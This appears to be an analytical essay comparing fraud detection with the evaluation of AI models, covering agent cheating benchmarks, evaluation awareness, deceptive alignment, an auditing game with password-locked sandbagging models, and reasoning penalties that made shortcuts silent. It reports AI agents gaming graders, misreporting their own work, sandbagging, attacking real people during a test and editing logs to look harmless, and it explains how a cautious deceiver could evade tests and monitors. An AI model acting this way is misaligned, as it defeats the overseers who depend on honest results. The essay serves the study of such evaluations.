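Tests in December 2026 gave more encouraging results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, cheated in 8.0%. Faisal reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

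GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is not comparable to the 47% that GPT-6 Astra scored on CheatBench, because the tests contain different temptations and define cheating differently. One of Gray Swan's scenarios, for instance, checks whether an agent asked to free up storage space will delete a file that another team is using. The two scores therefore do not show that OpenAI nearly solved the problem in a few months.

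Comparing successive models on the same test gives better evidence. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5. On CheatBench, the rate fell from 48.8% to about 11%, excluding sycophancy. Two organisations with different tests both found a large drop, so Opus 5.5 very probably cheats less than its predecessor in situations like these. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, but according to Faisal it pays for the public ones itself.

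Low rates in these tests may not carry over to agents that work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when that cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. A company that chose a model for its low cheating rate in solo tests could therefore see much more cheating once many copies worked together.

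When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The measured rate of cheating has fallen since then, which could be because developers have trained models to cheat less, or partly because models have learned to cheat in ways the monitors miss.

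## AI safety results that look too clean

METR remarked that it might worry more about a model with fewer visible faults. The AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn had already made a more general version of this point in *Smoke without fire is scary*, a 2022 essay on what a developer should conclude if its largest models look less capable of deception than its smaller ones.

Jermyn was concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing so that its developer will release it, and pursues other aims afterwards. To do this, a model has to understand its own situation, plan beyond the current round of training, and manipulate the people who rate its answers. Jermyn imagined a developer testing for these abilities in models of increasing size and finding that the scores rise at first, then fall among the largest models.

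The largest models may really be safer, because bigger models understand better what people want and so might be easier to align. Or they may have become good enough at deception to hide it. Jermyn thought the second explanation more natural, because abilities nearly always improve as models grow. A drop in signs of deception is therefore suspicious when the abilities that deception requires should be growing.

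One of the checks he suggested was to damage a large model slightly, for instance by adding random noise to its calculations. Damage shouldn't create an ability, so a model that scores higher afterwards was probably holding back. He expected to learn most from medium-sized models, because they might be barely able to hide what they can do and so might slip up.

Jermyn admitted that a model that can hide its abilities can also guess which patterns look suspicious. It could let its score level off instead of falling, and avoid any other pattern that testers are known to look for. He thought that above some level of ability, testers should stop trusting behavioural tests, whatever the results.

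### Can good behaviour be evidence of deception?

One objection to treating clean results as a warning sign is that if catching a model in a deception is evidence that it deceives, failing to catch it can't be evidence of that too. Probability theory requires a person's confidence that the model deceives before a test to equal the average of their possible confidence levels after it, weighted by how likely each result is, so someone who would become more suspicious whatever the result should already have been more suspicious before the test.

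The objection is correct about deception as a whole, but there is more than one kind of deceiver. Suppose a tester thinks that a model is probably honest, but may be a clumsy deceiver that usually gets caught or a skilled one that never does:

| The model is | Before the test | Chance of a clean test | After a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 100% | 82% |
| A clumsy deceiver | 30% | 10% | 4% |
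| A skilled deceiver | 10% | 100% | 14% |

The test comes out clean 73% of the time (0.60 + 0.03 + 0.10). A clean result lowers the probability of deception of either kind from 40% to about 18%, but raises the probability of skilled deception from 10% to about 14%. If the model fails, it is certainly a clumsy deceiver, so the probability of deception rises to 100% and that of skilled deception drops to zero. Weighted by how likely each result is, the updated probabilities average to their original values of 40% for deception (0.73 × 17.8% + 0.27 × 100%) and 10% for skilled deception (0.73 × 13.7%).

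A clean test should make the tester less worried about deception in general but slightly more worried about skilled deception, which tests can't catch. Skilled deception becomes more probable only because the test has nearly ruled out the clumsy kind. An honest model is still six times as likely as a skilled deceiver, just as it was before the test, because both always pass.

The tester's starting point matters much more, and it depends on the size of the model. If the total probability of deception is still 40% but the model is too weak to be a skilled deceiver, a clean test cuts that probability to about 6%. If the model is so capable that the 40% consists of 10% clumsy and 30% skilled deception, a clean test only cuts it to about 34%. The same result is therefore far less reassuring for the more capable model. I think this is the most defensible version of Jermyn's argument, and it doesn't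 require treating good behaviour as evidence of deception.

A clean record counts against a model only if an honest model would sometimes fail. If an honest model carelessly fails 3% of tests, and a skilled deceiver is careful enough never to fail, the honest model would have only about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests. With the priors in the table, a perfect record would then raise the probability of skilled deception to about 78%. This estimate depends on how often honest performers fail, as it did with the thirteen unanimous witnesses at the police line-up, and nobody has a good figure for that in AI. Better training could also push the honest failure rate close to zero, and a skilled deceiver could deliberately make a few harmless mistakes.

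### How often models suspect a test

A deceptive AI that behaves well only in tests must be able to tell when it is being tested. This ability seems to grow with model size. Nguyen and colleagues examined the internal states of 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest, and found that larger models recognised tests better, according to Failure First's *Can You Catch an AI That Knows It's Being Watched?*. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

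Estimates of how often models suspect a test vary enormously:

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Evaluation awareness | 1–2% |
| Experimental models | Evaluation awareness | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, a version from during development | Stated awareness of an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated awareness of an alignment test | 16% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
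| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Considering whether it was in a test | 96% |

The first two figures come from a talk by the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception (Hobbhahn, 2025, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). Forkast reported the GPT figures, which are also Apollo's. The last figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and refers to one test before the model's release, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

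The two figures for Mythos 5.2 differ so much partly because they count different things. The 96% includes cases where the model briefly wonders whether it is in a test, then carries on as normal. The 43% comes from Anthropic's own audit, in which an investigator looked at the model's internal states and a second system scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. On this measure, the figure for three earlier Claude models was 32% to 36%. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of awareness.

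A model can also suspect a test without being able to tell tests from real work. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, one participant notes that models voice the same suspicion during real work, for example when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real jobs, its suspicions would be of little use in deciding when to misbehave. The 96% figure therefore means little without the matching rate for real work.

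The fall from 43% to 16% between the two GPT models is ambiguous in the way Jermyn described. GPT-5.6 Sol may have suspected tests less often, or it may have mentioned its suspicions less often, perhaps because training removed the visible signs. Anthropic seems to take the second possibility seriously for its own models, since its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that when Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6, it cited the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't assess the model properly.

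Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. AISI built a simulation in which the model works as a coding agent inside an AI company, and found that this substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could not reliably tell transcripts from this simulation apart from records of real work by AISI staff. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes another method, in which developers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation and let the new model continue it.

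Making tests realistic helps most against a model that misbehaves unless it suspects it is being tested. A more cautious deceiver would behave well by default and wait until it was sure that an opportunity was real. It could do this without detecting tests, by judging how hard its current situation would be to fake. A tester can easily invent an email that offers a model control of a bank, but can't easily invent years of consistent company records that the model can search freely. A test could therefore miss a cautious deceiver even if no model suspects that it is a test.

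### Changing what the model believes

The best way to find out whether a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior is to change that suspicion. In experiments Hobbhahn reports, a model did more covert harm when the experimenters removed its awareness of being tested, and less when they inserted that awareness. Interfering with a model could have side effects, but side effects alone would be unlikely to produce these opposite results.

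In November 2026, the pseudonymous researcher peralice ran a simpler experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, that tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. Its cheating rate was about zero on almost every task and about 10% overall, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. The model at first seemed "almost unbelievably honest". When the automatic grader did report cheating, peralice first blamed the grader, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. A closer look showed that the account was false. Fable 5.2 had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

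For one tempting task, peralice then added an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. peralice concluded that the model exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

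This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also used only one ordinary task for comparison. But it shows how to use a suspiciously clean result. The low score prompted someone to read the traces and vary the conditions, and the evidence came from those checks rather than from the score.

Gray Swan measured low cheating rates for recent models in December. If some models have learned to recognise traps, an unknown part of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

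In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if awareness of a test always made models behave better.

They also found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Models did better when told the correct purpose and worse when told a wrong one, and the models that most often guessed wrong had the biggest gaps between tests and real use. For instance, a model that thinks a test measures whether it finishes the job might ignore a warning it would otherwise respect.

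This may explain why peralice's line worked on Fable 5.2. Its description of the benchmark, "measures agent behaviour", revealed roughly what the test was for as well as that it was a test. This is only a guess, though, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

Together, the experiments show that a safety score can depend on what the model thinks the test is about. They don't support a standard correction, such as assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. That seems clearly right, but it is hard to say how large the influence is in a given case.

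In AISI's sabotage tests, for example, Claude Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was more likely to produce output that didn't match its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either, but AISI warned that evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios limited what it could conclude. AISI and Anthropic both later found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they openly disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

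### What this says about intent

A model that cheats less when it knows it is being tested isn't necessarily trying to deceive, though it may look more like the bluffing poker player than the whining dog on Smith and colleagues' scale. They mention a model whose developers trained it to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. It responds to the name and probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Similarly, training that rewards careful behaviour in test-like settings could give a model a habit of being careful whenever a prompt looks like a test.

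In Hsu and Arnesen's results, the models responded to the purpose of the test rather than to the mere mention of one, which suggests something more flexible than a reflex. Still, trying to do what an examiner wants isn't deception. To show strategic deception, a tester would need evidence that the model behaved well in order to make people believe something false about how it would behave later, and none of these experiments provides it. Fable 5.2's false account of its own code comes closer, because it misdescribed work that peralice could check, but a tester would still need to rule out a careless error.

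Bad behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues discuss an honesty benchmark that casts the model as a secret agent guarding a classified facility. If the model lies about the facility, it may be deceiving someone or playing its assigned role. When a model misbehaves in a simulation, its developer can always suggest that the model knew nobody would get hurt.

The excuse that a model thought it was only in a test looks weaker after an incident at AISI in July 2026. During a hacking test, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had no connection to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations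 where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. I agree, because the model has shown that it will misbehave under at least one belief it might also form in real use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence.

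### Low scores on dangerous-capability tests

A low score on a test of dangerous skills can also look too clean. Developers use these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, could reach the public with too few safeguards.

A model can fail these tests on purpose, but unless it cheats, it can't pass a hard one without having the skill. A high score is therefore good evidence of ability, while a low score may reflect inability, unwillingness or a badly designed test.

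Models can sandbag when asked to, but there is much less evidence that they do it unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI's review in December 2025 found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. That finding is fairly reassuring about 2025 models, but it depends on how well anyone could have detected sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. A model that decided to fail without writing that down would be much harder to catch.

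A model's score can also drop without any plan to hide an ability. A post in Ivanov's forum thread describes testers who planted false labels in their tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when tasks were labelled as tests of dangerous hacking skills, or when refusal was labelled as the desired behaviour. It rarely mentioned the label in its answer, although its reasoning seemed to show that it knew it was being tested. Perhaps GPT-5 was just being cautious about tasks labelled as dangerous. The effect on the score is the same as sandbagging, and anyone who read the score as a measure of skill would have underestimated the model.

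### An auditing game with hidden sandbaggers

In 2025, researchers from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the most thorough test yet of whether investigators can find sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

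The red team made two sandbaggers by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless a "password" appeared in the prompt. With the password they performed at full strength, which proved that they still had the ability. One sandbagger, called Cedar, underperformed on many kinds of test. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was a trivial formatting detail, a list of available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

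The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab, like Oak, overused double negatives. Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the weak Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

The blue team could compare each model with an ordinary copy of the weak Llama model, but not with the other four. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal states. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train them. The table shows how likely it thought sandbagging was after each phase.

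| Model | The truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team correctly judged only Oak, a sandbagger. It accused all three honest models and cleared Cedar, the other sandbagger, writing that it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Flagging one of two sandbaggers and all three honest models gives a likelihood ratio of one-half, so an accusation was slightly better evidence of honesty than of sandbagging. Five models are far too few to estimate such a ratio, but the team was clearly far from telling the two groups apart.

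Even the team's one correct verdict was partly luck. The team was most suspicious of Oak on a set of reasoning problems, where it gave a 92% probability that Oak was sandbagging, but Oak was doing its best. On the hacking challenges, where Oak really was sandbagging, the team gave a probability of 75%, after finding that a different prompt raised Oak's score by 8 points.

Checking for unusual patterns of performance failed because Cedar had none. It copied a real weak model across many tests, so its scores and mistakes looked like that model's. In one problem, it had to count the musical instruments in a list that also included furniture. Cedar gave the right answer, 11, when it had the password. The weak Llama model answered 6. Without the password, Cedar muddled the list and answered 8, which gave no sign that it knew the right answer.

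Reading transcripts and varying the prompts had mostly worked in an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort. Sandbaggers trained on data from a model told to do badly were easier to spot than those trained to imitate a model that really was bad. Someone inventing fund returns might similarly copy the record of a mediocre fund to make them harder to detect.

Honest models had uneven scores for reasons other than sandbagging. The red team included noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) because the weak Llama model was very good at it, drawing 97% of games against a perfect opponent, while some larger models did worse. An investigator who expects larger models to be better at everything would suspect the larger ones of holding back. The blue team gave an 80% probability that Baobab was sandbagging on this game and 90% for Maple. Yew probably led to the same mistake, since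 it looked like a large model but scored like a small one.

This is also a problem for Jermyn's argument. He relied on the rule that abilities grow with size and treated exceptions as suspicious. The rule is generally true, but in this game all the exceptions were honest, and the worst offender followed no suspicious pattern.

Looking inside the models worked somewhat better. The blue team used probes, simple programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but double negatives also triggered them, as the red team had hoped. The blue team found the probes hard to interpret and didn't rely on them, although it would have done somewhat better if it had.

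Training was the method that worked best. The blue team briefly trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. Maple's scores looked less suspicious than before, so the team lowered its estimate for Maple to 49%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because it now doubted its earlier, correct verdict on Oak.

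It had run out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges, or to train Yew at all. Later analysis showed that with this training it would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew. Some false alarms would have remained, since training also made Baobab better at hard science questions. An honest model can improve with practice, so improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

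The details of the training mattered. Training the model on a correct answer from a different test, where it wasn't sandbagging, didn't work, and neither did training it not to refuse requests. After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the models' internal activity, much as Jermyn had proposed. This showed some promise, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues distinguish between detecting sandbagging and removing it, and removal was much easier. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. A tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't have to decide whether it was sandbagging. The tester can train every model on a few correct answers and use the higher score. If a model wasn't sandbagging, it has only had some unnecessary training.

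The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this kind may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model adopts in pursuit of its own goals. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas testers may have no correct example to train on for a dangerous skill that no human or other model has mastered. Outside testers also need the developer's permission to train a model.

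For now, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to include this kind of training in their tests. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's AI Code of Practice already requires developers to test models in ways that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and to leave a safety margin for what the tests might have missed.

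## Where the comparison between fraud and AI holds and where it fails

The case for reading AI test results as an investigator reads fund returns depends on five premises:

1. Deception leaves a pattern that an investigator can recognise.
2. The investigator knows roughly what honest results look like.
3. The deceiver can't cheaply imitate those results.
4. Someone can check the claim against a source the deceiver doesn't control.
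5. Someone who sees the evidence will act on it.

Madoff's case met the first four conditions, and his scheme lasted so long because it didn't meet the fifth. The method needs all five, so if each held independently in 80% of cases, the method would work only about a third of the time. But the conditions aren't independent. A more capable model makes it harder to know what honest results look like, and it is also better at imitating them.

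### Motives that leave a pattern

Madoff needed to keep his clients from getting nervous and withdrawing their money. A realistic number of losing months would have made them nervous, so he reported fewer than an honest fund would have. This was more than carelessness, and he couldn't have corrected it without hurting his business.

The essay *No general method to detect fraud* questions whether any set of rules can catch a good deception. It gives the example of Edward Thorp, who worked out mathematically how to beat casinos at blackjack. He won less than his system predicted because the dealers were cheating him, and he made serious money only after he came back with two professional magicians who could spot the tricks. This example supports statistical warning signs more than the essay allows, because Thorp could tell from his poor results that something was wrong. However, he needed the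 magicians' knowledge of card cheating to find out what it was.

Another of its examples is harder to answer. A swindler writes to, say, 64,000 people and tells half that the market will rise this month and the other half that it will fall. Next month he writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After six months, 1,000 people have received six correct predictions in a row. None of them can find anything wrong with the record, because it is true. Only someone who saw all the letters would notice the trick. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score does much the same thing.

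The essay also argues that Madoff's results were never extreme enough to arouse suspicion on their own. That is true of his average return, but his low volatility puzzled traders years before the collapse.

Whether an AI's deception leaves a pattern depends on its motive. A model that cheats to raise its score leaves evidence, though often in the trace or in a second test rather than in the score. But a model that behaves well in order to be released needs a clean safety record, which an honest model would also produce, so the two models' results need not differ. Suspiciously good performance is therefore a much stronger warning sign on capability tests than on safety tests.

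### Honest results that change within months

Fund investigators can use decades of returns to judge what an honest manager might achieve. AI testers lack a comparable baseline because a score that was impossible last year may be ordinary now.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics research, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. By the standards of even two years earlier, a score this high with almost no failures has two of the marks of a suspicious result.

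The best explanation is that the model is that good. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had published the answers, and Astra still solved 46 problems without internet access. An automated review of the traces found no agent that had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off system it worked in. Some of the physicists had used AI tools while preparing their problems, so a few answers may have leaked. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 46, and a leak could explain both scores only if it had reached two companies and covered most of the problems.

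At first the researchers thought Astra had failed several more problems. When they consulted the physicists who wrote the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answers all turned out to be right. An investigator who trusted the original solutions would have underestimated the model and might then have found its later scores suspicious.

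Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking Astra's apparent mistakes, which can only raise its score. Rechecking its apparent successes too would probably make little difference here, because an agent could hardly guess the numerical answers, so two independent calculations that agree are very likely both right.

Wrong answer keys can be common. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred very hard maths problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

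Errors like these limit how high an honest model can score. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%. A score of 85% would then be strong evidence of contamination, because a model that hadn't seen the answers could match a wrong one only by making the same mistake as the problem's author. Testers could plant a few wrong answers in a secret key to detect contamination, much as CheatBench planted a false jigsaw count.

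An unexpected success can also have an innocent cause that nobody foresaw. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved it by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author hadn't known the paper existed. Whether this counts as fair depends on what the problem was meant to measure, but the model broke no stated rule.

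Testers can partly avoid the need for a historical baseline by comparing the same model's scores under two conditions, as Cursor did when it restricted web access. The gap between the scores is informative regardless of how earlier models scored.

### The price of looking honest

Madoff would have lost clients by making his returns look honest, but an AI agent that cheats gives up far less by keeping its score plausible. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of a 200-question test without cheating. If it cheats on ten of the questions it would have failed, its score rises to 75%. Chance alone gives scores on a test of this size a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so nobody would find 75% odd, but the extra five points may be enough to overtake a rival.

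Most of the cheating testers have found so far is less restrained. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't estimate its abilities. To show restraint, a model would have to know what score is plausible and give up marks beyond it, but training normally rewards every extra mark. A model that cheats out of habit will therefore tend to score higher than is plausible. This is a good reason to expect flags to work on current agents, but the reasoning doesn't extend well to a model that is trying to avoid detection.

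Low scores on tests of dangerous skills are even easier to imitate. In the auditing game, Cedar passed for a weaker model, but only because its developers had trained it to. Fraudsters can do something similar by inventing figures that fit Benford's law.

### When training removes the sign and leaves the conduct

A fraudster who wants to avoid a known flag has to learn about it and change what he does, but training can change a model's behavior so that it avoids the flag without the model knowing about it or intending to avoid it.

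In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned the most reward. Suppose honest work passes a coding task 30% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. To discourage shortcuts, the developer subtracts 0.7 points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions one.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
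| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 |

The penalty works as intended on shortcuts the model writes about, which now earn less reward than honest work. But silent shortcuts earn three times as much as honest work, so if the model ever happens to take one, training will reinforce it. The developer sees mentions of shortcuts disappear and may conclude that the model has improved.

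Google did something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's longer safety report. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

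If the shortcuts became 26% more common, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the words would have reported a large improvement.

The change also made reasoning that mentions no shortcut much weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose 20% of solutions involve a shortcut, and the reasoning behind an honest solution never mentions one. Finding no mention would have cut the probability of a shortcut from 20% to about 3% at the start of the run, but only to about 8% by the end.

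This was a single small run, and no production model came out of it. The 26% figure counts features that tend to go with cheating, not confirmed cases. But in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in this run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused more cheating, since models often find more shortcuts as training continues.

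Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same danger applies to training against any other sign of deception, including a model's statements that it is being tested. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping some checks out of training. This is difficult, because a check in effect becomes part of the training if the developer keeps adjusting the training until a model passes it.

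### Ponzi payouts and good behaviour in tests

Madoff's clients took their successful withdrawals as proof that the fund was sound. The payments were real, and so is a model's good behaviour in a test, such as refusing to help with a crime or admitting to a mistake. But a fraudster also has good reason to pay withdrawals, and a deceptive model also has good reason to behave well when tested.

If an honest model and a deceptive one would both certainly pass every test, 1,000 passes are no better than one for telling them apart. A long record of passes is reassuring only if a deceptive model would sometimes fail.

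The comparison fails over time, because a Ponzi scheme builds up a debt, while a model that behaves well in tests does not. If a fund takes in $1 billion, earns nothing and reports gains of 10% a year, then after ten years its clients believe they have $2.6 billion, but the fund has at most $1 billion. Sooner or later they will try to withdraw more than the fund has. The model could go on behaving well indefinitely, without anything like the rush of withdrawals in 2008 to expose it.

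Madoff's fraud could also have been confirmed on any day he was running it, because a clearing house could have checked that the shares were missing. A model that would misbehave only when it was sure of a real opportunity may not have done anything wrong yet, in which case no record of its past conduct could expose it. Testers would have to find out what it would do in other circumstances, which is much harder than checking whether a share exists.

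If such a model misbehaved after release, that wouldn't prove it had deceived anyone. It might have learned good behavior that didn't carry over to unfamiliar situations. There is no similarly innocent explanation for paying old investors with new investors' money.

### Checks that no fund manager faces

AI testers have some checks that Markopolos lacked. They can run the same model again under different conditions, read its trace and examine its internal activity. They can also train a copy on one correct answer and see whether its score jumps. Many of these checks are cheap. One run of Astra with web access on all 50 physics problems cost about $116.

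The agent's trace is the closest equivalent to the clearing house's records, as long as the agent can't alter it. In the July 2026 hacking test in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, agents took action against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs, which used several models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that when someone publicly challenged one agent's work, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI still had its own transcripts, in which it eventually found 19 actions against real people or organisations.

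But nobody was reading those transcripts as the agents worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had already had the record they needed for three days, but nothing had prompted them to look at it, much as the SEC could have asked for Madoff's clearing records at any time.

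The most useful checks also depend on access. Anyone can ask a public model questions, but usually only the developer of a commercial model can examine its internals, train a copy of it, or search its training data for test questions. Much of the evidence needed to check an AI model therefore belongs to the company whose product is being tested, whereas the independent record in Madoff's case belonged to a clearing house with no stake in his success.

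Publishing a test can also spoil it. Chandra and colleagues have published their problems so that others can repeat the test, but this will make a later model's high score harder to interpret.

### How OpenAI came to own most of FrontierMath

Secret questions are a good protection only if the developer can't see them. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2.0%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing.

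Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder cites a forum post saying that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped create the problems hadn't known about it. Replying in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI called the inconsistent communication a mistake and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

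When Epoch AI tested the released o3, the model scored about 10%, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports. The drop from OpenAI's headline figure of 25% has plausible innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three: OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more computing power, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290. OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's result. The gap is therefore better evidence of how a company picks its headline figure than of whether it trained on the answers.

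The held-out problems allow a more direct test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. On a smaller set of even harder problems, it solved 25% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

This is mildly reassuring, but the test isn't very sensitive. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the main problems and lacked them for only 53, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7.5 points. The comparison would need a true gap of about 21 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems, so in principle it could have worked out solutions to train on.

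The deal made OpenAI's own figure depend on a promise that outsiders couldn't check. But Branford and Kraft go too far when they argue that it "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Epoch AI was free to publish its own results for any model, and it published one that was much less flattering to its funder.

### What developers do with a warning

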